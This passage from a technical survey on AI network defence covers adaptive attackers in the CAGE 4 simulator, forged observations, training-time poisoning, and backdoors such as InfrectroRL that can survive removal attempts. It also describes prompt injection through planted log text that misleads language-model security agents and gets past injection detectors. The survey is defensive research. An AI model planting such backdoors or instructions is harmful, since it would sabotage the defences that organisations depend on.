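Most of the attackers discussed so far followed a script. A real intruder can watch how a defender reacts and change methods, and may be able to practise on a copy of the defender. An adaptive attacker is trained or adjusted against a particular defender. Researchers have recently built several for CAGE 4, but all their results come from simulators.

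### Best response and exploitability

Let $V(\pi,\alpha)$ be the average score of a defender with policy $\pi$ against attacker $\alpha$, and let $K$ be the set of attackers that are possible. The best response to the defender is the attacker that pushes its score lowest:

$$\alpha^*(\pi)=\arg\min_{\alpha\in K}V(\pi,\alpha)$$

Exploitability compares the defender's score against that attacker with the best score that any defender could guarantee:

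$$E(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\min_{\alpha\in K}V(\pi',\alpha)-\min_{\alpha\in K}V(\pi,\alpha)$$

An optimal defender has an exploitability of zero. In this invented example, there are only two defenders and three attackers:

| Defender | Direct attacker | Roaming attacker | Patient attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | −100 | −300 |
| B | −60 | −80 | −90 |

Defender B can guarantee a score of −90 and defender A only −300, so A's exploitability is 210. A benchmark with only the direct and roaming attackers would rank A first, because A averages −60 and B averages −70 against those two.

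Researchers cannot try every possible attacker. If they find some attacker $\hat\alpha$, they know only that

$$\min_{\alpha\in K}V(\pi,\alpha)\le V(\pi,\hat\alpha)$$

The defender's worst case is at least as bad as the worst result the trained attackers found, and may be much worse. Someone who had only the first two attackers would put A's worst case at −100. A search that finds no successful attack proves even less, because it may have missed one.

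Exploitability is harder to estimate than worst-case loss because it also depends on what the best possible defender could guarantee, which nobody knows for CAGE 4. Part of a heavy loss to a strong attacker may be unavoidable, so the studies below measure a defender's losses rather than its exploitability.

The answer also depends on which attackers belong in $K$. Adding attackers can only lower the defender's worst case or leave it unchanged. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) gave CAGE 2 attackers two new abilities, flooding a machine's services with traffic and using an exploit that monitoring detects 10% of the time instead of 95%. Nobody knew how best to use these abilities, so the researchers had to train attackers to find out. Attackers rewarded for progress through the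 stages of an intrusion succeeded more often than attackers trained on CAGE 2's original reward. Using only the original reward would therefore have made the same defender look stronger.

These definitions assume that the attacker's goal is to lower the defender's score. A spy who copies files without disrupting anyone's work might barely affect a CAGE 4 score, so even a true best response under that score could miss the attack an organisation fears most.

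### Adversarial policies in games

The approach comes from research on simulated games. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers against fixed opponents in contests between simulated humanoids. Because the opponent's policy no longer changed, it was part of the attacker's environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning could search for a way to beat it. In one contest, a runner had to get past a blocker. The trained blocker usually won by collapsing on the ground, which put the runner in a situation its training had not prepared it for, and the runner fell over without being touched. The runner did much better when the researchers hid the blocker's position from it.

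Even programs that play better than any human can have weaknesses that a trained attacker finds. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against the Go program KataGo at superhuman settings. People could learn the attacker's method and win with it unaided. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of protecting Go programs and trained new attackers that beat all three. A high average score, even a superhuman one, is therefore poor evidence of how a policy will perform in the worst case.

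### A failed search and a later success

Shaikh, Bastian and Shah tested a two-level attacker in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (May 2026). A language model sets the strategy every 20 steps, or sooner if an action fails, by choosing a type of action, a target and how much risk to take. A controller trained with PPO then picks one of ten actions at every step. The language model does not change during training. The controller's reward is the reverse of the defender's, with bonuses for progressing through the intrusion and following the language model's plan, and small penalties for attempting steps out of order. In some versions, the language model also writes a review of each episode and reads it before later ones.

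The framework is meant for testing security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) systems, which companies use to run playbooks, but the experiment did not include one. The defender was H-MARL Expert in CAGE 4. An attack counted as successful if the attacker broke into at least one machine beyond its original foothold during an episode.

| Attacker | Successful episodes out of 200 |
|---|---|
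| Qwen3-1.7B with trained controller | 200 |
| The same, with written reviews | 199 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B with trained controller | 188 |
| The same, with written reviews | 182 |
| QwQ-32B, the best of 14 language models acting alone | 60 |
| Qwen3-1.7B alone | 2 |
| Trained controller alone | 0 |

The reviews made little difference to success but changed how the attackers behaved. With reviews, the Qwen3 version attempted about 3 exploits, escalations or disruptions per episode instead of 18, while the Foundation-Sec version attempted more than it did without them.

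The controller trained without a language model spent nearly every step scanning for machines. Shaikh, Bastian and Shah concluded that reinforcement learning alone was insufficient for this task. However, they acknowledged that they had designed the reward for the combined system and had not tuned it for the controller alone.

By September, members of the same group had a much stronger attacker that used no language model. In *No One Architecture Fits All*, Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained both the planner and the controller with reinforcement learning, and rewarded them only for what the defender lost. They also made the test harder by requiring the attacker to disrupt at least one machine, not just break in. Three versions of this attacker succeeded in 68.5%, 72% and 78.5% of episodes against an H-MARL expert defender, while the best attacker built only from language models succeeded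 in 18%. The zero in May was therefore a failure of the search and not evidence that the defender was robust.

The same type of reinforcement-learning attacker failed in CyberWheel, another network-defence simulator. On a network of 1,010 machines, it disrupted nothing in 600 episodes and gained root access in at most 3.5% of episodes. An attacker built on the Foundation-Sec language model disrupted a machine in 55% of episodes against the same defender, so someone who tested only with reinforcement learning might have concluded that the defender was safe.

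The September results also show that a successful break-in may do little harm. One language-model attacker gained root access in every CAGE 4 episode but disrupted a machine in only 2% of them. The May framework's 100% success rate could therefore also involve very little harm, and its evaluation gives no defender scores that would settle the question. Even the 78.5% is hard to interpret, because the September comparison did not include CAGE 4's standard scripted attacker, whose disruption rate could be much lower or only slightly lower.

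Attackers may also underperform because the CAGE 4 simulator, as Rice and colleagues point out, ignores requests from busy attackers as well as busy defenders. The standard attacker waits until it is free, but a learned attacker that acts at every step could waste many of its moves. Rice and colleagues have not measured how much this affects performance.

### Trident

Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, took a different approach in August. Their attacker doesn't consult a language model during the intrusion. It uses language models beforehand to write a new attack script, tests the script against the defender and learns from the result. Training repeats these steps:

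1. A summariser condenses the log of an earlier simulated attack. It keeps the important events, such as successful break-ins, and a sample of the failures.
2. A planner, a language model with 7 billion parameters, reads the summary and proposes a strategy.
3. A second language model, the coder, turns the strategy into a program. If the program crashes, the coder has up to three attempts at repairing it.
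4. The simulator runs the program against the defender, whose policy stays fixed, and calculates a reward from the log.
5. The training algorithm updates the planner. The summariser and coder do not change.

The planner proposes eight strategies for each summary, and the algorithm scores each one relative to the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

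Here $r_i$ is the reward for strategy $i$. For example, if four strategies had rewards of 2, 4, 4 and 10, the mean would be 5 and the standard deviation 3. The last strategy would get 1.67 and the first −1, and the update would make strategies like the last one more likely.

The attacker's reward in CAGE 4 counts the access it gained and the services it disrupted, with deductions for failed and invalid actions. The reward does not include the defender's score, but the two were strongly and negatively correlated (between −0.87 and −0.94). Programs that tried to read information hidden from a real attacker, such as which services were decoys, received a large penalty.

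In CAGE 4, the generated program is an edited version of the standard attacker. The edits can change how the attacker interprets its observations, which machines it prefers and how likely it is to take each action. Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate planner against each of four defenders and tested each over three runs of 500 episodes.

| Defender | Standard attacker | Untrained planner | Step-by-step learned attacker | Trident |
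|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP's design, retrained | −202 | −499 | −311 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −598 | −272 | −850 |
| A second H-MARL defender | −941 | −1,701 | −315 | −2,242 |
| MARL, separately trained defenders | −171 | −436 | −262 | −1,717 |

The step-by-step attacker, which used PPO and no language model, did less damage than Trident to all four defenders, despite having more than three times as much training in the simulator. Its search also failed against the second H-MARL defender, where it did only a third as much damage as the standard script.

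Masukawa and colleagues also replaced the planner with GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, without training it for the task. Against it, KEEP's design scored −351 and H-MARL Expert scored −192, less damage than the small untrained planner caused. This is weak evidence about the larger model, because the researchers had developed their prompts for the smaller one. The comparison with Trident also favoured the untrained planners, because their averages left out programs that failed to run, while Trident's included them.

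Trident also attacked a PPO defender on a 15-machine network in CyberWheel and reduced its reward from 4,575 to 36. The step-by-step attacker reduced it slightly further, to −66, so Trident's advantage in CAGE 4 did not carry over.

The CyberWheel defender earns much of its reward when the attacker falls for decoys. Trident learned to abandon a machine after repeated failures, which helped it avoid decoys. The 99% drop in the defender's reward therefore partly reflects this avoidance, and does not measure how many real servers Trident disabled. Trident learned to avoid decoys only because the researchers penalised it for attacking them. Without the penalty, it attacked decoys repeatedly for the reward, and the defender's reward rose too.

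Even Trident's strongest attacks probably do not show a defender's worst case. In a side experiment, Masukawa and colleagues removed the coder's repair attempts and trained three attackers against H-MARL Expert. Two were weaker than the full system, leaving the defender at −646 and −741, but the third took it to −1,358. Masukawa and colleagues call that run an outlier, which is fair when comparing training methods, but it is the most informative run for judging how badly H-MARL Expert can do.

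Masukawa and colleagues would have to rebuild the method's prompts, log parsers and rewards for each new simulator, which would take considerable work. There is also some doubt about which version of KEEP's design they tested. Rice and colleagues found that the trained policy in Trident's public code has different settings from those in the paper, and they could not tell whether that policy produced the published score.

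### What the 628% average means

Masukawa and colleagues report that Trident reduced the performance of the four CAGE 4 defenders by 628% on average. This figure is the mean increase in loss, which was 930% for KEEP's design, 541% for H-MARL Expert, 138% for the second H-MARL defender and 903% for MARL.

Each percentage depends heavily on the defender's starting score. An extra loss of 700 points is an increase of more than 500% for a defender that usually loses 133, but only about 75% for one that usually loses 941. The second H-MARL defender had the worst final score of the four and the smallest percentage increase. If we average the scores before calculating the increase, the loss rises from 362 to 1,723 points, or 376%, which is still severe but much lower than 628%.

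A better comparison is with the do-nothing score of −6,593.

| Defender | Share of the do-nothing loss avoided against the standard attacker | The same, against Trident |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP's design, retrained | 97% | 68% |
| H-MARL Expert | 98% | 87% |
| A second H-MARL defender | 86% | 66% |
| MARL | 97% | 74% |

On this measure, the defenders got much worse but were still far better than no defence. The last column probably understates the share of harm they prevented, because Rice and colleagues measured the −6,593 against the standard attacker, and an undefended network would probably lose more to an attacker as aggressive as Trident's. Neither team reports how a do-nothing defender scores against the harsher attackers, so the true share is unknown.

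### An attacker written by hand

Rice and colleagues got a similar result without any learning. They wrote an attacker by hand, choosing new values for the settings that Trident's planner can change without searching for the best ones. It has the same actions as the standard attacker but concentrates on causing disruption. It takes full control of machines sooner, then spends less time exploring and more time interfering with services. Unlike the standard attacker, it also prefers to return to machines it already controls.

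This attacker took KEEP from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert from −136 to −843, about six times the usual loss for both. Rice and colleagues also tested KEEP against milder versions, which separate the two changes:

| Attacker | KEEP's score |
|---|---|
| Standard | −187 |
| New action probabilities only | −317 |
| Also gives 4% of its preference to machines it controls | −325 |
| 16% | −539 |
| 32% | −773 |
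| 48% | −928 |
| 64% (the full version) | −1,116 |

The new action probabilities added about 130 points to the loss, and the preference for controlled machines added another 800. The preference might have less effect with the standard action probabilities, a combination Rice and colleagues did not test. KEEP seems to cope well with an attacker that moves on after taking a machine, but not with one that repeatedly returns to do damage.

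Much of this loss was avoidable in principle. Rice and colleagues wrote a simple rule that restores machines using the simulator's hidden record of which ones are compromised. Against the same attacker, it scored −275, compared with KEEP's −1,116. Both used about 74 Restores per episode, so the rule did better by restoring the right machines at the right time. No real defender has such a record. The gap between the scores comes partly from KEEP's choices and partly from what KEEP cannot see, so it does not measure KEEP's exploitability.

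Testing against a wider range of scripted attackers might not have revealed the problem. Rice and colleagues also ran KEEP against eight others that Masukawa and colleagues had used to generate training data. Seven did less damage than the standard attacker. Six of those seven concentrated on one part of the network, and KEEP scored between −99 and −127 against them. A team that tested only these would have concluded that KEEP was robust to changes in the attacker.

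### Changed goals and adaptation

An attacker can do more damage because it pursues a more harmful goal, which would hurt almost any defender, or because it has adapted to the behaviour of the defender it faces. The hand-written attacker is an example of the first case. It was not tuned to either defender, and it multiplied both defenders' losses by about six.

The changed goal seems to account for nearly all of H-MARL Expert's extra loss. The hand-written attacker lowered its score to −843 in the main test and to an average of −883 over six runs, compared with −850 for Trident. Apart from one run that reached −1,358, Trident's training produced nothing more damaging than the hand-written attacker. Even the untrained planner caused about two-thirds as much extra loss as the trained one.

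Training the attacker mattered much more against KEEP's design. The hand-written attacker added about 930 points to KEEP's loss, roughly half of the 1,880 that Trident added, and the untrained planner added only 16% as much as Trident. These comparisons are approximate, because Rice and colleagues tested the released KEEP policy and Masukawa and colleagues tested a retrained one.

An attacker that does more damage after training may have adapted to its target, or it may have become more destructive in general. One change that Masukawa and colleagues describe, a preference for machines where the attacker already has access, is close to what Rice and colleagues wrote by hand. Running each trained attacker against all four defenders would test for adaptation directly. If the attacker trained against KEEP's design did far more damage to that design than to the others, that would be evidence of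 adaptation. Masukawa and colleagues do not report this test.

Attackers need practice to adapt to a defender, so an organisation's risk depends partly on how much practice they can get. Trident's planner learned from about 2,400 full episodes against each CAGE 4 defender, whereas an intruder on a live network would probably get a few attempts at most before someone noticed. But an attacker with a copy of the defender could practise in private, and anyone can download the weights of KEEP and H-MARL Expert. A company that sold the same trained defender to many customers would give attackers a similar opportunity.

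An attacker can change its goal without practising against the defender or having a copy of it. Rice and colleagues needed to know how the simulator worked and which of the attacker's settings to change, but an intruder who wants to cause as much disruption as possible may behave somewhat like their attacker without knowing anything about the defender.

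## How false data, poisoned training and planted instructions mislead a defender

Trident and the other attackers described so far win by choosing better moves. The defender's alerts may be noisy, but they are not forged. An attacker can also corrupt the information a defender depends on: its observations, its training or, if it is a language model, the text it reads. The evidence on these attacks comes only partly from network defence, and the rest comes from video games and AI agents that do other IT work.

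### Altered observations

Let $x$ be the observation that honest sensors would have produced and $\tilde{x}=x+\delta$ the one that reaches the defender. Research on image classifiers usually limits the size of the change:

$$\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$$

With $p=\infty$, no number in the input may change by more than $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, an attacker can change every pixel of a photograph without visibly altering it.

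Limiting the change to each input value to $\epsilon$ doesn't suit CAGE 2's 52-bit observations. Because each bit is either 0 or 1, any $\epsilon$ below 1 forbids all changes, while an $\epsilon$ of 1 lets the attacker rewrite the whole observation. Changing just a machine's two access bits from 00 to 11 makes a clean machine appear to be under the attacker's root control. Real logs have the same problem, since changing one character of an account name can identify a different account.

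A more useful limit specifies which fields the attacker can change and how many at once:

$$\delta_i=0\ \text{ for } i\notin C,\qquad \|\delta\|_0\le k$$

Here $C$ is the set of fields the attacker can change, and $\|\delta\|_0$ is the number of fields that change. An intruder with root access to a workstation can falsify that workstation's own logs but not the firewall's record of its traffic. In CAGE 2, one machine's four bits have 12 valid combinations, so this intruder can choose among 11 false readings at each step. A tester could try all 11 to see whether any causes a harmful response. If the attacker can falsify the readings of any two of the 13 machines, there are 9,438 ways to do so at each step, and the number of possible sequences multiplies with each further step.

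An intruder can also mislead a defender without forging anything. In the master's thesis *The Art of Digital Deception*, Meijer (2024) trained an attacker in CybORG to influence a fixed defender through the observations that the attacker's own actions produced. The defender's ability to protect the operational server fell by more than 40%. Checking the logs for tampering would not have helped, because the logged events had really happened.

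### False readings during training

The most detailed experiments on forged observations in network defence are several years old. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (Han, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2018) used an emulated network of 32 machines, three of which the attacker already held. The defender could isolate and patch a machine, reconnect it, or move the critical server elsewhere. Its detection system caught 90% of compromises and raised no false alarms. Han and colleagues trained one defender with Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, and another with A3C, which adjusts the policy directly, as PPO does. Without interference, the Double DQN defender kept 21 machines clean and connected to the server, and the A3C defender kept 20.

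The attack took place while the defenders were still learning. At each step, the attacker made one compromised machine look clean and one clean machine look compromised. Against Double DQN, it chose the pair of false readings that made the defender's preferred next action look as bad as possible:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}Q(s'+\delta,a')$$

$Q$ is the defender's own estimate of an action's long-term value, $s'$ is the true next observation and $a'$ is the action the defender would have taken. Learning from the false observation steered the defender away from actions that worked.

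With these two false readings per step, the average number of machines saved fell from 21 to 3.3 for Double DQN and from 20 to 4.9 for A3C. That version let the attacker falsify readings for any machine in the network, which is unrealistic. When the attacker could make only two particular machines look compromised and two others look clean, the defenders still saved less than half as many machines as without the attack. The attack also worked when confined to the first three steps of each episode. Tampering with rewards did much less harm. Reversing the sign of up to 5% of them delayed the Double DQN defender's learning, but the defender still found the best strategy.

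In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) repeated the attack on an emulated network of 100 machines, of which the attacker could see only 34 or 51. The attacker had no access to the defender's policy, so it trained a substitute on the visible part of the network and used the substitute to choose the false readings. In the strongest version, with up to four false readings per step, the attacker compromised the critical server in almost every run. Keeping a policy secret is therefore weak protection against this attack.

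The researchers also tested two countermeasures. In 2018 they slightly increased the reward for deliberate actions that had gone well, to offset the attacker's influence. They called this adversarial training, a term that usually means training on simulated attacks. It helped on the small network, but Han and colleagues found it did not work well on the larger one. They replaced it with a method that tries reversing individual readings and keeps the reversals that make the defender's preferred action look best. This reduced the share of runs in which the server was compromised from nearly 100% to below 30% on average, even when the defender misjudged how many readings were false. Without an attack, the defender usually still learned the best strategy, but training took much longer.

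Neither countermeasure faced an attacker that had adapted to it. In the Go experiments described earlier, new attackers beat all three protections, which is a reason to expect both countermeasures to do worse against an attacker that adapts. The attack works only if the defender is learning from data the attacker can alter. An organisation can avoid it by training the policy elsewhere and freezing it before use, although a frozen policy cannot adjust to a changing network. False readings can still mislead a frozen policy.

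Independent sensors make forgery harder in both cases. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends comparing the events a program sent with those that reached the analysis system, and checking whether one source accounts for a suspicious share of the results. The comparison would expose tampering in transit, but not false events sent by a compromised machine. Detecting those requires a sensor outside the intruder's control, such as a network switch that records the machine's traffic. The paper illustrates its checks with an invented example and does not measure how well they work.

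### Provoked overreaction

An attacker can disrupt a company's work by creating signs of an intrusion on healthy machines, which leads the company's own defender to isolate them. The earlier calculation, in which alerts from two independent detectors justified shutting down the ordering system, assumed that the detectors made mistakes by chance. An attacker who can set off both detectors at will can have the system shut down at any time. Limiting how many machines the defender may isolate would cap the damage but would not make the defender harder to fool.

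Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define an attack of this kind, which they call Shadow-Jitter. The attacker distorts, delays or replays some of the data that the defender monitors, within four limits:

| Limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| $\epsilon$ | The size of each change |
| $\kappa$ | The share of data channels the attacker controls |
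| $\Delta_{\max}$ | How far the attacker can delay a reading |
| $\rho$ | The amount of false data added to past records, relative to the genuine data |

They also assume that at least one trustworthy source of data survives and that the attacker cannot alter the defender's software.

Their defender has several safeguards against acting on false evidence. It first learns from past records which events normally cause which others. Heavy network traffic from a machine with no matching program activity, for example, would not fit what it has learned. It then uses these relationships to restrict the order of its actions, so that it must collect evidence between a first alert and a disruptive response. At each stage, it chooses among the permitted actions using two policies, one rewarded mainly for stopping threats and the other for opposing unjustified responses. If the two disagree too much,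 or a combined score for the quality of the evidence is too low, the defender stops and refers the decision to a person.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on CICIoT2023, a public dataset of labelled traffic from internet-connected devices in a laboratory. They compared it with three existing detectors and with versions of itself that each lacked one part.

| System | Attacks detected | Harmless cases flagged as attacks |
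|---|---|---|
| Full system | 96.1% | 1.8% |
| Best of the three existing detectors | 94.1% | 8.4% |
| Without the causal model | 95.9% | 59.4% |
| Without the cautious policy | 96.3% | 21.2% |
| Without the threat-stopping policy | 97.2% | 25.1% |

These are good detection results, but they do not measure resistance to provoked overreaction. The task was to label traffic as an attack or harmless, and no table includes a result with Shadow-Jitter switched on. The last row is also hard to reconcile with the design, because removing the policy that favours intervention should have made the system more cautious, but the system flagged about 14 times as many harmless cases without it.

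The system's precision, the share of its alarms that were real attacks, was 99.7%. The published rates imply that the test data contained roughly six attacks for every harmless case. If one case in 10,000 were an attack, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 0.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also offer mathematical guarantees. One is that adding a check that can only veto disruptive actions never increases the number of mistaken ones. This is true of any veto, including one that blocks everything. Another limits how far manipulated data can raise the rate of mistaken responses:

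$$|P_{\text{manipulated}}-P_{\text{normal}}|\le d_{TV}$$

Each $P$ is the probability that harmless activity provokes a disruptive response. The total variation distance, $d_{TV}$, is the largest difference in any event's probability between the normal and manipulated data. If the attacker can alter only 5% of harmless records, the rate of mistaken responses can rise by at most five percentage points. But Shadow-Jitter's limit on the size of each change allows a tiny change to every record. This can push the distance to its maximum of 1, at which point the guarantee no longer limits the rate of mistaken responses.

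Attackers may also be able to exploit the safeguards. If they can make the evidence ambiguous, they can make the two policies disagree, which stops the automatic response until a person decides. During a fast intrusion, that delay may help them more than a mistaken shutdown would. The causal model is also vulnerable because it learns from records that the attacker may have partly falsified. Zhang and colleagues leave tests of sustained poisoning to later work.

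### Poisoned training and backdoors

Poisoning corrupts a policy before anyone uses it. In its most deliberate form, it leaves a backdoor: the policy behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its observation, and then takes an action that the attacker has chosen. The standard description of an observation with the trigger in it is

$$\tilde{s}=(1-m)\circ s+m\circ\Delta$$

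Here $s$ is the ordinary observation, $m$ is a mask that is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, $\Delta$ holds the trigger's values, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. A standard CAGE 4 evaluation gives each defender 50,000 observations. If the trigger occurs by chance in one observation in a million, the evaluation has about a 5% chance of including it. Even if it did appear, one bad action among 50,000 would hardly affect the score.

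*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an attack called Q-Incept, which the researchers tested in CAGE 2, a network-defence simulator, while poisoning 1% of the training data. Q-Incept alters the training record so that the learner credits the attacker's chosen action with the good results of a different one. A version without this step never succeeded more than 5% of the time, and the full attack did significantly better. In an Atari game, the false rewards were indistinguishable from natural ones, so a check for unusual rewards would have missed them.

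Such attacks require access to the training process. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) presents two that need less access. One of them, TrojanentRL, is hidden in the rollout buffer, the software component that stores recent experience for the learner. Developers often take this component from a public library and rarely inspect it. Every policy they train with the corrupted copy acquires the backdoor, even if they retrain from scratch.

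InfrectroRL alters a trained policy and needs no training data. It changes a few weights to create a path through the neural network, with one neuron in each layer. The path stays inactive on ordinary inputs. When the trigger appears, the path's signal grows from layer to layer until it outweighs everything else the network computes. An attacker could download a published policy, modify it and upload it again under a similar name.

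Vyas and colleagues tested both attacks on six Atari video games, not on networks. The trigger was a small patch of pixels.

| Measure, range over six games | TrojanentRL | InfrectroRL |
|---|---|---|
| Normal performance kept when the trigger was absent | 76–100% | 85–100% |
| Performance lost when the trigger was present | 41–100% | 73–100% |
| Attacker's chosen action taken when the trigger was present | 23–100% | 99–100% |

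Vyas and colleagues also ran two existing methods for removing backdoors, SHINE and BIRD, on policies for three of the games. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, both methods restored the score of a policy with an older backdoor to 20 or more, but the policy with InfrectroRL's backdoor stayed at about −20. They attribute the failure to how these defences look for triggers in the observations. The claim that TrojanentRL survives retraining is supported by an argument rather than a test of this kind. It assumes that the developer retrains with the same corrupted software library, and using a clean copy would remove the cause.

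These percentages don't directly measure the risk to network defenders. An attacker who controls the screen can place a pixel anywhere, but on a network the trigger would have to be something the attacker can make the sensors report. Vyas (2025), in *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggests a specific sequence of packets or combination of machine states as the trigger, and names CybORG as a place to test the idea. Scanning a few machines in an unusual order might be enough, and an intruder could do that easily.

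The same thesis proposes a detector that monitors the activity of neurons inside the policy instead of searching its observations. In MiniGrid, a simple maze-like game, the best version had an AUC of 0.98, meaning it ranked a triggered case above a clean one 98% of the time. This result also has yet to be repeated on a network defender.

Checking where software and weights came from is a more immediate precaution. Attackers have already planted a malicious package, torchtriton, in the supply chain of the machine-learning library PyTorch, though it did not target a defence policy. A digital signature can confirm that a file is the one its publisher released, but it cannot reveal a backdoor that was there before signing or one that appears later. Vyas also simulated an attack that corrupts a running policy in the computer's memory, which no check of the stored file would catch.

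### Instructions hidden in logs

A language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text. In a prompt injection, an attacker adds text to the evidence, and the model treats that text as an instruction. Many records that a security agent reads contain words chosen by outsiders, such as file names, web addresses, login names and support tickets, so an attacker can often add text to them without breaking into anything.

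The scores in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* do not measure how well a language-model defender would cope with planted text. The defenders read descriptions of the CAGE 4 network that software had generated from the simulator's state, and CAGE 4's attackers choose from a fixed list of actions that does not include writing messages.

Text planted in system records can mislead agents that diagnose and repair faults in IT systems, which are closely related to cyber-defence agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that Pasquini and colleagues used this attack against agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and succeeded in 90% of attempts on average. The attack also got past three tools designed to detect prompt injection. Both models are now old, and the rate for current ones could be quite different. Even without an explicit command, a false error message that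 names a cause and a remedy can be enough, because the agent's job is to find causes and apply remedies.

One countermeasure is to separate the data from anything that could serve as an instruction. Log entries have a known structure, so software can identify the fields that outsiders can fill and clean them before the model reads the entry. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that this kind of cleaning blocked attacks in which crafted requests led IT agents to compromise their own systems, and that it did not impair the agents' normal work. Cleaning may do more harm to an intrusion defender's work, because the text of a strange web request, which is mostly noise to an agent repairing a slow server, may be the defender's best evidence of how the attacker got in.

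Another approach is to accept that some planted text will get through and restrict what the model can do. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a security agent whose model can only pick an action from a fixed list. Ordinary software then builds the command from a template and checks each detail before sending it. A filter also screens log content before the model reads it. On a collection of attacks written for security agents, the filter raised the share of planted instructions detected from 25.0% to 94.5%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless inputs.

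The remaining 5.5% matters because an attacker can try many wordings. If the filter's misses were independent, at least one of 20 attempts would get past it about 68% of the time. The model might not obey an instruction that gets through, and the detection figures do not measure how often it does.

The closed list of actions is a second barrier. In a live exercise with three multi-stage attacks, the model sometimes chose the wrong target or drifted from the intended action, and the surrounding software stopped both kinds of mistake before any command went out. The list prevents an attacker from making the agent run arbitrary code, but it offers less protection when the harmful action is on the list. Any useful list must include isolating a machine, so a planted message that leads the model to isolate a healthy server produces a valid command, which only a check on the evidence or the target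 can stop.

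## Training defenders against the worst case

When a trained attacker finds a weakness in a defender, the obvious remedy is to train the defender against that attacker. This often fixes the weakness, but it can create a new one or bring back an old one. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to improve a defender's worst result across many attackers. All their findings come from simulators or abstract games.

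### How alternating training can go in circles

The simplest scheme alternates between training a defender against the current attacker and training an attacker against the new defender. The MiniCAGE scores from McFadden and colleagues' tests with unfamiliar attackers show how this can fail.

| Defender trained against | Score against B-line | Score against Meander | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
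| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −104.1 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −79.0 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −79.2 |

If both sides can choose only from this table and the attacker starts with B-line, the defender's best reply is the B-line specialist. The attacker then switches to Meander, against which that specialist loses 104.1 points, so the defender switches to the Meander specialist. The attacker's best reply to that is B-line, and the cycle repeats.

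Each switch is the best reply to the opponent's last move, but the worst case only alternates between −104.1 and −79.0. The defender trained on both attackers is never chosen because it is not the best reply to either attacker alone. Training against a single fixed attacker is equivalent to stopping this process after the first move.

A neural network can cycle in the same way if learning to beat the new attacker overwrites what it learned about the old one. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to early research on evolving populations of competing programs. Those populations lost traits that seemed useless at one stage but needed them later.

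### Choosing between defenders at random

A defender can break the cycle by choosing its policy at random at the start of each intrusion. Let $p$ be the probability of using the Meander specialist and $1-p$ the probability of using the defender trained on both attackers. The average scores against B-line and Meander are

$$V_B=-79.0p-40.2(1-p)=-40.2-38.8p$$

$$V_M=-61.0p-79.2(1-p)=-79.2+18.2p$$

Raising $p$ makes the first score worse and the second better, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal:

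$$-40.2-38.8p=-79.2+18.2p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{39.0}{57.0}=0.684$$

Using the Meander specialist 68.4% of the time and the other defender 31.6% of the time gives an average of −66.7 against either attacker. The best single defender has a worst case of −79.0, so mixing the two improves the worst case by about 12 points without further training.

Adding the B-line specialist to the mixture would not help. Against an attacker that uses B-line 31.9% of the time and Meander 68.1%, the other two defenders each score −66.7 and the B-line specialist scores −76.9, so no mixture of the three can guarantee more than −66.7. The attacker's mixture and the two-defender mixture form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

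The −66.7 is an average over many intrusions, and any one of them can go much worse. The guarantee also holds only if the attacker doesn't know which policy was drawn. An attacker that knew would use B-line against the Meander specialist and Meander against the other, lowering the average to −79.1 and eliminating the whole gain.

A new attacker can also break the guarantee. Suppose an invented third attacker holds the B-line specialist to −120, the Meander specialist to −150 and the defender trained on both to −90. Against the mixture it averages

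$$0.684\times(-150)+0.316\times(-90)\approx-131$$

With this attacker in the table, the best choice is to always use the defender trained on both attackers, which guarantees a score of at least −90. This is lower than the earlier −66.7, but the defender is safer because the earlier figure was calculated without this attacker, against which the earlier choice would have lost 131 points.

### The double-oracle method

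The double-oracle method repeatedly searches for such missing attackers and for better defenders. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a best response.

1. Start with a few policies on each side and simulate every pairing to fill in a table of scores.
2. Solve the table for each side's equilibrium mixture.
3. Train a new defender against the attackers' mixture and a new attacker against the defenders' mixture. The opponents do not change during this training.
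4. Add both new policies to the table, simulate their pairings and return to step 2. Stop when neither new policy does better than its own side's current mixture.

In the MiniCAGE example, the next defender would train against B-line in 31.9% of episodes and Meander in the rest. The next attacker would face the Meander specialist in 68.4% of episodes and the defender trained against both attackers in the rest. The loop keeps old policies in the table, so it never drops an earlier attacker from consideration, whereas alternating training can.

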